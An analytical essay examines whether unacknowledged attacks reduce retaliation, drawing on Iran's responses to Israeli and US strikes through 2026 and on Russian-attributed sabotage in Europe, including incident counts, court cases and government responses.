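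| April 19, 2024 | A strike damages an air defense radar near Isfahan | Israel stays silent | Small drones, no damage, no proven link to Israel | None |
| July 31, 2024 | An explosion in Tehran kills Ismail Haniyeh, the leader of Hamas | Israel stays silent until December 23 | Blames Israel at once | None for two months, then a missile attack after further killings |
| October 26, 2024 | Israeli jets bomb air defenses and missile factories | Israel announces it during the attack | Limited damage | Threats, but no attack |
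| June 13, 2025 | Israel bombs nuclear sites and kills senior commanders | Israel announces it at once | A declaration of war | Missiles the same day, then a 12-day war |
| June 22, 2025 | The US bombs three nuclear sites | President Trump announces it within hours | A grave breach of international law | 14 missiles at a US base in Qatar, after a warning |
| Autumn 2026 | Limited US strikes along Iran's southern coast | Unannounced; officials confirm some anonymously | Explosions; later, specific American attacks | No claimed attack on US forces in Gulf states for about two months, then several in Bahrain |

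### Sabotage of the nuclear program

The Stuxnet worm made Iran's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, run at damaging speeds while their operators saw recordings of normal readings. Iran removed about a thousand centrifuges around the end of 2009. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread beyond the enrichment plant, and that November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that enemies had disrupted some centrifuges. In 2012 the *New York Times*, citing officials, reported that Stuxnet was a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government confirmed it.

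Iran did not fire missiles in response to Stuxnet, but it may have retaliated with cyberattacks. Between late 2011 and 2013, Iranian hackers repeatedly flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. A leaked US National Security Agency document linked these attacks to Western action against Iran's nuclear program. Sanctions on Iranian oil and banks were tightening at the same time, so Stuxnet was probably only one cause.

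After the blast at Natanz in July 2020, Iranian officials first spoke of an incident in a building under construction, then said they knew the cause but would not reveal it yet, for security reasons. In August the atomic energy agency called it sabotage. Israel's silence and the absence of any visible attacker both helped them to delay. After another incident in April 2021, they barely delayed. The agency's spokesman reported an accident in the morning, its head called it terrorism by evening, and the foreign minister blamed Israel the next day.

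Naming Israel didn't oblige Iran to bomb it. Iran responded to the killing of Fakhrizadeh and the 2021 explosion by enriching uranium further. Power reactors typically use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent, and President Hassan Rouhani presented the move to 60 percent as a response to the sabotage. For Israel, which wanted to slow the program down, that may have been worse than a few missile strikes. Anyone who counts only military reprisals would record both cases as restraint.

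Iran also had diplomatic reasons to avoid a fight. When Fakhrizadeh died, Joe Biden was weeks from taking office and had promised to return to the nuclear deal that Trump had abandoned. Talks on reviving the deal had just begun in Vienna when the power failed at Natanz. Iranian leaders said on both occasions that Israel was trying to provoke them into ruining their chances of a deal. They might have held back for the same reason if Israel had claimed the attacks.

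### The consulate and Isfahan

Israel struck the Iranian consulate in Damascus and, 18 days later, struck near Isfahan. It acknowledged neither strike, and the same leaders in Tehran decided how to respond to each. Iran answered the consulate strike with its first direct attack on Israel from Iranian soil, but did not retaliate for the strike near Isfahan.

Israel did little to hide its responsibility for the consulate attack. Its military spokesman told CNN that the building was really a military headquarters, even though Israel had not admitted attacking it. The Pentagon said the next day that it believed Israel was responsible. Israel's role in the Isfahan strike was little better concealed. American officials told reporters within hours that Israel had carried it out, and Itamar Ben-Gvir, an Israeli minister, posted a single slang word meaning "lame", which readers took as a complaint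 that the strike was too weak.

The difference in damage better explains why Iran responded differently to the two strikes. The consulate strike killed seven Guards, including two generals, in a building Iran regarded as equivalent to its own territory. Israel had killed other Guards in Syria that winter, and Iran had reason to expect more deaths if it did nothing. The strike near Isfahan killed nobody. It damaged one radar in an air-defense battery that protected the Natanz nuclear plant but left the plant alone, showing that Israel could get through Iran's defenses.

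Iran's barrage had also changed the situation before the Isfahan strike. Iran's mission to the United Nations invoked self-defense and declared that the matter "can be deemed concluded". After Isfahan, Tehran could end the exchange having made the larger and more spectacular attack. Iran might have found it harder to dismiss the Israeli strike on the radar if the barrage had not come first.

Israel's silence seems to have helped Iran play down the attack in public. Foreign Minister Hossein Amir-Abdollahian compared the weapons to "toys that our children play with" and told NBC that nobody had proved a connection to Israel, which he could not have said if Israel had claimed the attack. But he had already decided what he wanted to say. Iranian officials could have shown the wreckage and blamed Israel, as they had blamed it for the consulate strike. The denial suited a government that preferred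 to stop, but there is little sign that it created that preference.

In the consulate case, contrary to the theory of third-party cover, that cover may have made retaliation more likely. When Russia proposed that the Security Council condemn the strike, the United States, Britain and France objected, partly because they said the facts were still unclear. Iran's UN mission later said that a condemnation might have made punishing Israel unnecessary. That may have been an excuse, since Iran had been promising revenge from the first day. If the statement was sincere, Israel's silence gave its allies a reason for withholding a condemnation that might have averted Iran's missile attack.

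### Isfahan and the October strikes

On October 26, 2024, Israel openly attacked Iran, after striking it in April without claiming responsibility. The Israeli military announced the operation while its jets were still in the air and released a picture of commanders directing it. The attack hit far more than the one radar struck in April. It destroyed air defenses around several sites, damaged factories that made fuel for ballistic missiles, and killed four Iranian soldiers.

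Iran didn't retaliate for the October attack, even though it was larger than the April attack and killed people, and Israel boasted about it. If Israel publicly dares Iran to respond by claiming an attack, all three differences should have made October much harder to ignore. The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that an admission doesn't by itself force a government to retaliate.

Other differences, however, discouraged Iran from retaliating. Israel had spared Iran's oil industry and its main nuclear plants, as the Biden administration had urged, and Axios reported that Israel had told Iran in advance what it would hit. Iran was also weaker than in April. Israel had killed most of the leadership of Hezbollah, whose rockets were supposed to deter such an attack, and the October strikes left Iran with fewer defenses against another one. Ten days after the strikes, Trump won the American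 election, which gave Tehran another reason to wait.

The admission may still have affected what Iranian leaders said. After the Isfahan attack, they could treat the subject as closed. After the October attack, the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, first said that people should neither exaggerate nor minimize it, and a week later promised a "crushing response". Commanders repeated the promise for months. The publicity may have put pressure on Iran to retaliate, but the pressure was manageable, and Iran responded with threats that it did not carry out.

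### Haniyeh's killing and the late admission

Haniyeh had come to Tehran for President Masoud Pezeshkian's inauguration and was staying in a Revolutionary Guards guesthouse. The attack deeply embarrassed his hosts. Khamenei blamed Israel the same day and promised harsh punishment, but Iran did not retaliate immediately.

Iran fired more than 180 ballistic missiles on October 1. The Revolutionary Guards said they were avenging Haniyeh, the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah, and an Iranian general killed with Nasrallah. Israel had claimed the strike on Nasrallah three days earlier. Iran did not answer the unclaimed killing of Haniyeh for two months but responded within days of the claimed killing of Nasrallah, which is what we would expect if silence restrains retaliation.

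Pezeshkian explained the delay differently, saying that American and European leaders had promised a ceasefire in Gaza if Iran did not avenge Haniyeh. He complained that they had lied. Nasrallah also mattered much more to Iran's security than Haniyeh did, and with Hezbollah collapsing, Iran had little left to preserve by waiting. Israel's silence may have made the two-month wait easier to defend, but Iranians had no doubt that Israel was responsible, and their leaders never claimed to doubt it.

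Israel admitted the killing on December 23, when Defense Minister Israel Katz mentioned it in a speech threatening the Houthis. Iran's ambassador wrote to the United Nations that this "brazen" confession showed that Iran's October missile attack had been legitimate. Iran took no military action in response to the admission. It had already retaliated for the killing, and its ally Assad had fallen two weeks before. Like Israel's admission that it had bombed the Syrian reactor, this one came so late that it tests only whether acknowledgment can revive an old grievance.

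### The open attacks of June 2025

Israel could not have plausibly denied the attack of June 13, 2025, in which about 200 of its aircraft took part. Iran's armed forces had lost their most senior commanders by morning and would surely have retaliated whatever Israel said. Mossad agents inside Iran had also used smuggled drones and other weapons against air defenses and missile launchers. Israel had left this kind of sabotage unacknowledged for years, but this time Mossad published footage of it the same day. With a war already under way, Israel could no longer avoid retaliation by keeping quiet, and it wanted Iranians to know how deeply it had penetrated their country.

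The American attack nine days later is harder to reconcile with the insult theory. Trump made the highly provocative claim on television that the bombers had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Iran replied the next day by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving the defenders enough warning to prepare. It pointed out that the Americans had used the same number of bombs. Trump thanked Iran for the notice, and a ceasefire followed within a day.

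A public attack seems to have required a public response, but a fairly harmless one was enough. The risk of serious escalation after an admission may therefore depend on whether the target can stage a response that its own people will accept and the attacker can overlook. Iran could do this in Qatar because it had a base to target and a way to pass on a warning.

### Unannounced American strikes in 2026

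The United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed Khamenei in the opening attacks. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the fighting, but talks stalled. The United States continued to blockade Iranian ports, and Iran restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

At first the Americans announced their strikes on the Iranian coast. Nukta reported that in one round, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said it had hit more than 80 targets, and the Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted dozens of American facilities in Bahrain and Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Iran says it hits US-linked targets as Bahrain reports drone attack* (2026) describes a similar sequence in late June, in which Iran openly retaliated for American air strikes.

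In the autumn the United States mostly stopped announcing its strikes. On November 2 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that American forces had bombed Qeshm, an Iranian island in the strait, that day and had been carrying out limited strikes in secret for several weeks. Two officials confirmed the attack to ABC News (*US carries out defensive airstrikes on Iran's Qeshm Island*, 2026). One said the military had stopped publicizing such strikes so that nobody would take them as a return to major combat. Another official told Stewart and Holland (*US carries out 'defensive' strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island, officials say*, 2026) that the Americans were responding to surface-to-air missiles. Central Command did not answer either outlet's questions.

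The explanation from the official quoted by ABC almost exactly matches Carson's signaling theory, in which an attacker keeps quiet to show that it wants the conflict to stay limited. Such a motive is rarely on record within weeks. But telling a reporter that the strikes are not a return to major combat sends that message more clearly than silence does, and Washington could also have sent it in an open statement.

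Silence was also useful at home. The midterm elections were on November 3, and Trump had just said "we haven't been doing any fighting for months". Political Wire's *U.S. Strikes Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) sets that remark beside the *Journal*'s story. Xinhua's *U.S. strikes Iran's Qeshm Island near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes him boasting on the day of the strike that oil prices were falling because people did not expect a war. An announcement might have alarmed voters and oil traders even if Tehran had understood it perfectly.

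Tehran's first public account was vague. According to *US Strikes Iran's Qeshm Island* (DeCamp, 2026), state media reported explosions on Qeshm, and residents described two aircraft overhead. The Guards said they had brought down two American drones earlier in the day, which a US official denied. Pezeshkian remained willing to negotiate, but other officials were warning that any new attack would bring an unrestrained response. They could keep that threat credible only by not treating the bombing of Qeshm as such an attack.

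That changed eleven days later, on November 13, when the Guards said they had targeted an American early-warning radar in Bahrain. It was their first claimed attack on US forces in a Gulf state since early September, according to Reuters' *Iran's Guards say they targeted a US early-warning radar in Bahrain* (2026). They called it retaliation for an air attack on a telecommunications tower in Sirik, a coastal county near the strait. They followed it with drone attacks on November 15 and 17, and the American military said it had intercepted the drones and suffered no damage. Hours after the third attack, American jets hit Qeshm again. An unnamed official described this as self-defense. A local Iranian official quoted in Inquisitr's *U.S. jets strike missile launch site on Iran's Qeshm Island, official says* (2026) confirmed an American attack but said it had harmed no homes, businesses or infrastructure.

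On November 21 Iran attacked two bases in Bahrain with missiles and drones. According to DeCamp's *Iran's IRGC Says It Targeted US Bases in Bahrain* (2026), Iran's reasons included a strike on a radar on Hengam Island that Washington had not acknowledged. Washington's silence did not stop Iran from announcing the strike and citing it as grounds for retaliation.

### What ended the lull

Washington's silence and Iran's restraint roughly coincided. American officials told NBC that the Pentagon had not disclosed most of its strikes over the two months before mid-November (DeCamp, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*, 2026). For most of that time, Iran claimed no attack on American forces in the Gulf states. It had responded to earlier, announced strikes by openly attacking bases. This is probably the most favorable evidence in the Iranian record for the view that silence restrains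 retaliation.

This evidence is also easy to overrate. The unannounced strikes seem to have been much smaller than the round that hit more than 80 targets, so Iran had less to avenge. ABC News also reported that Iran had increased its attacks on commercial ships in the weeks before November 2. Iran may have preferred a target that hurt the Americans more at less risk.

The Guards cited the tower, the drones and later the Hengam radar as reasons for their attacks, but not the *Journal*'s disclosure. The timing is consistent with the disclosure having ended the lull by making restraint look weak. But if it had created irresistible pressure to retaliate, we might expect Iran to have acted sooner and to have avenged the strike on Qeshm that the story had made famous.

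The blockade is a more convincing cause. In *A 2-month lull ends with Iran's third strike on US targets* (Rising and Radjy, 2026), the analyst Hamidreza Azizi suggests that Tehran was weighing whether breaking the blockade by force would be less damaging than enduring it. Washington had never hidden the blockade, which was harming Iran far more than the loss of a tower. Bahrain had also just sentenced 64 people, most of them Shiite clerics, to life in prison for colluding with Iran, and the Guards' spokesman listed the treatment of Shiite religious authority among Bahrain's offenses.

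By early December the United States was bombing Iran's coast almost every other day, and fighting in the strait was at its most intense since the summer, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in DeCamp's *US Has Bombed Iran's Coast Almost Every Other Day* (2026). The newspaper's official sources also said that the November 21 attack had destroyed the radar of a Patriot air defense battery in Bahrain. The Pentagon had not disclosed the damage to its bases and called the *Times* report inaccurate, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon lashes out at 'inaccurate' report on hidden US drone losses* (2026).

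Washington was keeping quiet about both the attacks it had made and the losses it had suffered. Its silence about losses may have done more to limit the fighting, because Americans who don't know that Iran has destroyed a valuable radar won't demand revenge for it. The exchanges continued despite both silences. Iranian officials reserved their gravest threats, including attacks on data centers in the region, for a return to major American and Israeli bombing. The scale of an attack seems to have mattered more to them than whether Washington announced it.

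### How selection distorts the record

Comparing how often Iran retaliated after claimed and unclaimed attacks would be misleading, even with a hundred cases, because attackers stay silent when they expect silence to work.

Suppose silence has no effect on retaliation. To use invented numbers, targets retaliate for 10 percent of minor attacks and 70 percent of major ones, whether or not the attacker claims them. Attackers usually stay silent about minor attacks, where the target might choose not to respond, and claim major ones, which they can't hide anyway.

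| | Unclaimed | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor attacks | 50 | 10 |
| Major attacks | 10 | 30 |
| Expected reprisals | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 + 21 = 22 |
| Share followed by a reprisal | 20% | 55% |

Retaliation appears to be nearly three times as likely when the attacker claims responsibility, although the claims made no difference. The June 2025 war would contribute to this pattern because the attack's enormous scale led Israel to claim it and Iran to retaliate.

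The way attackers choose which attacks to claim can also hide a real benefit of silence. Suppose silence halves the risk of retaliation, from 80 to 40 percent against a strong target and from 10 to 5 percent against a weak one. If attackers carry out 50 attacks on each, and claim all those on the weak target and none on the strong one, they will suffer 20 reprisals after unclaimed attacks and 5 after claimed ones. Silence will appear to increase the risk, even though it prevented 20 reprisals. Israel's open strikes on a weakened Iran in October 2024, and on Syria after Assad's fall, fit this pattern of claiming attacks on weak targets.

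Comparing attacks of similar size on the same target helps, but Isfahan and October show how hard it is to find close matches. Historians would also need to know what the attacker privately expected. If Israeli leaders stayed silent in April 2024 because their intelligence showed that Iran already wanted to stop, then Iran's wish to stop explains both their silence and the lack of retaliation.

The target's statements are no more independent than the attacker's. Iran called the Isfahan weapons toys because it had decided not to respond, so its account is partly a result of its restraint and can't prove what caused that restraint. The comparison also leaves out the most successful sabotage, which the target still attributes to an equipment fault such as a failed pump or an overheated cable.

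The most informative cases would be those in which the attacker did not decide whether or when its role became public. Leaks come closest, because reporters decide when to publish. The *Journal*'s story about Qeshm was based on a leak, and Iran's response was neither immediate nor clearly connected to it. But somebody in Washington chose to talk to those reporters, perhaps because the strikes no longer seemed worth hiding, and a newspaper story is still not an admission. The ideal case would require an attacker to admit responsibility against its own interests, which attackers very seldom do.

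## Incident counts and court cases: sabotage in Europe since 2022

Russia has admitted none of the sabotage that European governments have attributed to it since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so Europe's record, unlike Iran's, allows no comparison of claimed and unclaimed attacks. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected accusations that it was waging hybrid war, a loose term for hostile acts short of open fighting. But Europe has had well over a hundred suspected incidents, and courts have tested the evidence in some of them.

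### Who counts, and by what rule

Researchers and reporters give different totals, mainly because they count different things. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), covers attacks and plots with physical effects. It includes an incident only if at least three credible sources pointed to the Russian government, directly or indirectly.

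The Associated Press counts any incident that European governments, prosecutors or other Western officials have blamed on Russia, a group linked to it, or its ally Belarus. The count also includes cyberattacks, propaganda and spying, according to the version of the agency's story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Insurance Journal (2025) published the agency's later total.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, has produced two datasets. StratNews Global describes the one from August 2025 as covering "suspected and confirmed" Russian sabotage. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) warns against comparing it with the November 2026 dataset, which also covers activities such as reconnaissance and intimidation. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism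 center in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC, includes cases once the evidence allows confident attribution to the Kremlin.

| Who counts | What qualifies | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Physical attacks and plots with three credible sources | 3 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 34 in 2024 |
| Associated Press | Hostile acts that officials blame on Russia or Belarus | 59 by March 2025, 145 by December 2025 |
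| IISS, 2025 | Suspected and confirmed sabotage | Almost four times as many in 2024 as in 2023 |
| IISS, 2026 | Russia-linked operations of several kinds | About 100 in the year to September 2025, about 90 in the next |
| ICCT | Cases with a confident attribution | 151 from February 2022 to February 2026 |

The fourfold increase comes from bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026). The 2026 IISS totals are estimates based on figures in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson rose from 7 incidents to 14 between the two years, and its share of all incidents rose from 7 to 16 percent, which implies totals of roughly 100 and 90. Incidents involving explosives rose from 4 to 11. Sabotage as a whole rose by 16 percent even though the total number of incidents fell.

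In the same week of November 2026, the risk firm Dragonfly reported a 62 percent increase in Russia-linked hybrid attacks. Both figures could be right. Flannery and Lopez Garrido note in *Sabotage, drones and airspace violations* (2026) that "hybrid threats" has no agreed definition. ICCT's dataset includes a case in which a group of Serbs left pigs' heads outside mosques in the Paris area, while the CSIS study covers GPS jamming and the use of migrants to put pressure on borders.

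Late discoveries also change the totals. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in February 2026, 29 had happened before its previous study ended, including 20 in 2024. Many cases become public only when investigators finish their work, so the latest months tend to look quieter than they were. This makes the apparent lull of 2025 harder to judge. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites a CSIS count of only four acts or attempted acts of sabotage in the first half of that year. ICCT has since added eight incidents from early 2025 to its broader dataset.

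Other entries may not be sabotage. The CSIS study lists an explosion at a BAE Systems weapons plant in Wales among its examples, but notes that the company found no evidence of sabotage. It also lists the Vezhen, a cargo ship that damaged a cable between Sweden and Latvia in January 2025. Swedish prosecutors had ruled out sabotage the month before the study appeared and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

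None of these datasets requires a conviction to count an incident, so their totals mostly reflect what officials and researchers believe. IISS recorded 29 incidents in Poland in the year to September 2026, and 16 of them led to arrests, which may not end in convictions. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 but rarely identified the perpetrators. Probably well under half of the recorded incidents have led to a conviction.

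Some of the convictions rest on strong evidence. Dylan Earl, a young British man, pleaded guilty to organizing the burning of a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. His messages connected him to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. In 2025 a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

### Recruits, middlemen and ships

Dragonfly found that Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022 but have carried out less than 10 percent since 2024. One reason is that Western governments expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats and intelligence officials between February 2022 and October 2024. Moscow then relied more on people it hired.

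A handler typically finds a recruit on Telegram, elsewhere online or through an acquaintance, and offers a little money for a simple task such as photographing a building. Later tasks are more dangerous and pay better. Some recruits never learn who is paying them. Of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's dataset, about 95 percent had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, 44 had criminal records and 11 were under 18. About half had traveled to the target country for the job and left right afterwards, which makes them harder to catch.

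Criminal gangs can put another layer between the handler and the arsonist. Poland blamed Russian intelligence for a fire near Warsaw at a ground station for Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army uses. Turkey detained 85 gang members in connection with the fire in October 2026, and Lithuanian police linked the same group to Starlink arson in three European Union countries. *Covert Wars, Criminal Gangs, and the ‘New Threat’ Environment*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, argues that working through gangs restores "a veneer of plausible deniability".

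The arrangement has drawbacks for Moscow, because hired criminals are less skilled than intelligence officers and have no diplomatic immunity. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, has said this gives his agency more ways to disrupt them. But police who arrest an arsonist may still be unable to show who gave the order. The campaign as a whole is an open secret, but Russia's role in any particular fire may therefore be quite uncertain, as the CIA's role in mining Nicaragua's harbors was at first.

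Commercial ships offer a different kind of cover. To get around sanctions on its oil, Russia uses a "shadow fleet" of tankers that sail under other countries' flags and whose owners are hard to trace. These ships can break an undersea cable by dragging an anchor, but ships also do this by accident. At a discussion held by CEPA, a Washington think tank, Mathieu Boulègue said that fishing and accidents cause most cable damage.

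### The incendiary parcels

In July 2024, parcels caught fire at courier depots in Leipzig in Germany, Birmingham in England and Jabłonów in Poland. They had been sent from Lithuania and contained electric massagers filled with a magnesium-based mixture. Investigators traced couriers and suspected organizers across several countries. German police tested copies of the devices and found that the fire-suppression systems on most airplanes would have had difficulty putting out the fires. A Polish prosecutor said the organizers were testing a route for parcels that would eventually go to the United States and Canada.

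Polish and Lithuanian authorities attributed the plot to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The Kremlin dismissed the accusation. CSIS lists one suspect, Alexander Suranovas, among the people European authorities have arrested or prosecuted. Polish authorities say one courier also carried explosives in cans disguised as tinned corn, and that the GRU planned to attach them to drones. This is one of the stronger cases because several countries recovered similar devices and could compare what their suspects had done. Still, a charge against a courier is weaker evidence of Moscow's involvement than a conviction of the person who gave the orders would be.

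The *New York Times* reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior aides had privately warned their Russian counterparts that the United States would hold Russia responsible if the parcels brought down an aircraft. If the report is right, Russia's denial did not stop Washington from deciding who was responsible or threatening consequences. Keeping the warning private let Washington make the threat without a public commitment. No such parcel is known to have brought down an airplane since then, but in October 2025 Polish and Romanian authorities foiled a plot to burn a Ukrainian courier company's building in Bucharest with two incendiary parcels.

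### The Eagle S

On Christmas Day 2024, a power cable between Finland and Estonia failed, and several telecommunications cables broke. The Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying gasoline from Russia, had just passed over them. Finnish officers boarded it from helicopters and took it into Finnish waters. One of its anchors was missing, and the navy later recovered an anchor from the seabed.

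This evidence ties the damage to the ship much more strongly than to Moscow. The officers said the anchor had come loose because of a mechanical fault. CSIS says Russia used the Eagle S for sabotage, but in January 2025 American and European officials told the *Washington Post* that intelligence on recent cable breaks pointed toward accidents by poorly trained crews on badly maintained ships.

Finnish prosecutors charged the Georgian captain and two other officers with aggravated criminal mischief and aggravated interference with telecommunications. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case without deciding whether they were guilty. The damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters, and the judges treated it as a navigation accident. The law of the sea gives jurisdiction over such accidents to the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries. The maritime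 law professor Henrik Ringbom complained that ships with an indifferent flag state could now break cables "without consequences".

The prosecutors appealed, as did Fingrid and Elering, the Finnish and Estonian companies that own the power cable, according to Demokraatti's *Hovioikeus* (2026). The Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously ruled in their favor on August 27, 2026. Martin reports in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (2026) that the judges located the alleged crimes in Finland because the damage affected its electricity and communications. They also held that the events were not legally a maritime accident. The court sent the case back to the district court, although the accused had left the country and the ruling could still go to Finland's Supreme Court.

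Twenty months after the cables broke, Finland had established only that its courts could hear the case. The verdict would concern what three officers did and intended, so neither a conviction nor an acquittal would show whether anyone in Moscow had given them an order.

### Later cables, railways and an airport

Finnish prosecutors had more success with the Fitburg, a cargo ship that damaged telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia on the last day of 2025. ACLED, a group that tracks political violence, reported that officials found sanctioned Russian steel aboard but at first did not publicly call the damage intentional. The ship had dragged an anchor chain and part of an anchor for about 130 kilometers, according to The Irish Times' *Finland court convicts Russian captain, Azerbaijani crew member over Baltic cable damage* (2026). In November 2026 a Finnish court convicted the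 Russian captain and an Azerbaijani crew member, and both received prison sentences (CircleID, *Finnish Court Jails Two Ship Crew Members for Baltic Sea Cable Damage*).

Sabotage on land can't be explained away as an accident with a ship's anchor. In November 2025 an explosive charge damaged railway tracks near the Polish village of Mika, on a line that carries supplies toward Ukraine. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the bombers had probably meant to destroy a train. On the same line, a passenger train carrying almost 500 people stopped abruptly after a broken overhead cable smashed its windows. Nobody was hurt. According to ICCT, three Ukrainians carried out the attack and escaped to Belarus, and one of them reportedly had a long relationship with Russian intelligence. Poland blamed Russia, closed the last Russian consulate in the country and sent 10,000 troops to guard infrastructure.

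In August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany, apparently aimed at a Ukrainian cargo plane. The explosives had not gone off. Four weeks later the German government publicly accused Russia and moved to close a consulate in Bonn and a Russian cultural center in Berlin.

### Nord Stream

On September 26, 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany. Many Western politicians and commentators suspected Russia, which had been cutting gas supplies to Europe. An adviser to Ukraine's president called the explosions a Russian terrorist attack. Russia denied involvement, and few people in Western capitals gave the denial much weight.

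German investigators instead looked into a yacht that a group had rented in the port of Rostock. In 2024 they obtained an arrest warrant for a Ukrainian diving instructor. Italian police arrested another Ukrainian, Serhii Kuznietsov, in August 2025, and Italy sent him to Germany that November. Kuznietsov denies taking part, and Ukraine's government denies ordering the attack. The German case could still turn out to be wrong, since warrants and arrests don't establish guilt. If it is right, Russia's denial was true, and a government that had retaliated against Russia in October 2022 would have punished the wrong country.

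The early suspicion relied on motive and Russia's record, which are also much of the evidence in other Baltic cases. Boulègue wants governments to treat Russia as "guilty until proven otherwise". That would have led to a faster response after the rail bombing in Poland, but probably to false accusations over Nord Stream and the Vezhen. Russia's record is a good reason to investigate it first, but it can't show that a particular anchor or bomb was part of a Russian operation, especially when others know Russia will be blamed.

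Germany remained one of Ukraine's largest supporters while German prosecutors pursued Ukrainians for destroying pipelines that supplied Germany. Kyiv's denial may have made that support easier to defend, but Germany's interest in keeping Russia from winning the war was probably a much stronger reason for it.

### What governments did

European governments have often named Russia, as Germany did after the attempted drone attack. They have also expelled officials, closed consulates, imposed sanctions on GRU officers and prosecuted recruits. In January 2025 NATO began Baltic Sentry, which uses ships, aircraft and drones to protect undersea cables and pipelines. Finland closed its land border with Russia in 2023, after Russia directed migrants across it. In November 2026 Estonia announced it would close all its crossings, after a suspected GRU plot against a drone manufacturer.

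No European government has publicly answered sabotage with military force or treated it as an armed attack that would bring in its NATO allies. Governments may have retaliated covertly, in which case the public record would understate their response.

Government responses have also been slow. David Kagan, one of the researchers in the CEPA discussion, complained that governments tie their responses to legal investigations and "courtroom standards of proof". The Eagle S case shows how long the legal process can take. But Germany blamed Russia for the Leipzig drone within a month, so a government that wants to act does not have to wait for a trial.

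Some governments would prefer to say less about sabotage. *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) describes deniable attacks as a discreet way to warn an adversary to change its behavior. The attacker leaves its responsibility officially unclear and implies that worse may follow, so the target can give way without appearing to. Western leaders may recognize the pattern in private and still play down the incidents in public. The dilemma Troitskiy identifies is that playing down attacks helps both sides avoid a direct conflict, but doing so too often makes the attacks seem normal and encourages more of them.

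Publicly acknowledging sabotage also has drawbacks. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, De Buchet (2025) argues that Russia can use exposed operations to intimidate people, and that too much publicity may suggest it can strike with impunity. But Kaja Kallas, when she was Estonia's prime minister, said that publicizing Russian influence operations weakened their effect. Publicity probably does more good when a government also announces arrests or penalties, because people then hear about the response along with the attack.

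So far the coercion has not achieved its main purpose. According to IISS, sabotage has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine, and European defense spending rose by about 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Smaller concessions would be harder to detect. For example, a company that turned down a Ukrainian contract after a fire would have little reason to say why.

### Denial or fear

Moscow's denials do not seem to be the main reason for Europe's restraint. Once the Polish and German governments had publicly blamed Russia, they could no longer claim not to know who was responsible, yet they still chose diplomatic penalties and better protection. Denial may have helped these governments earlier, while they were deciding what to say and persuading less certain allies.

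Fear of a nuclear-armed Russia better explains what European governments did after they named it as responsible. CSIS reports that some leaders have avoided blaming Moscow, and others have rejected stronger measures, because they worried about escalation. CSIS wants a tougher policy and considers these fears largely mistaken, so it has some reason to emphasize leaders' timidity. The fear also has limits, since the same governments send Ukraine weapons that kill Russian soldiers.

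The limited damage may explain Europe's restraint as much as Russia's strength does, since governments rarely use military force over something like a warehouse fire. In January 2024 the United States charged three men over a murder plot that it traced to Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States was willing to use force against it over other matters, but US officials still handled the plot as a crime. European governments might have responded to Russian arson in much the same way even if Russia had been weaker.

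A disaster that killed many people would better distinguish these explanations. The nearest precedent is Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Russia denied responsibility, and the Netherlands, which lost the most citizens, responded with sanctions and court cases. But the people who fired the missile probably mistook the airliner for a military plane, and Dutch leaders would have had no realistic military option even if Russia had confessed. Henry Wilkinson of Dragonfly sees growing signs of lethal intent in the current campaign, so Europe may yet have to respond to sabotage that kills many people.

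### Whether denial invites more sabotage

*The Danger of Standing Still* (Burchell 2026) attributes the increasingly frequent and overt attacks partly to Russia feeling emboldened. The early figures fit that view, since CSIS's count rose from 3 to 34 in two years while Moscow faced few consequences. But the lull of 2025, if it was real, is harder to explain this way, because Russia was denying everything then too. Arrests and expulsions may have contributed, although Small Wars Journal acknowledges that this is difficult to prove.

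Military need could also explain the rise in sabotage. RUSI's *Russia is Losing* argues that Russia is running short of conventional equipment and turns to hybrid attacks because they are cheap. If so, Moscow might continue them for as long as the war lasts, even after a firm response. Russia has persisted despite failing to stop European aid, which is consistent with either explanation.

Denial may therefore encourage sabotage mainly by helping to keep the penalties low. If the only penalties are a few expelled diplomats and some jailed recruits, the attacker has little reason to stop, whether or not anyone believes its denials. Closing consulates and borders hurts Russia more, so a decline in sabotage after the German and Estonian measures of autumn 2026 would be some evidence that penalties work. Researchers will have to wait to measure any decline, though, because the count for those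 months will look low at first and rise as investigators close their cases.

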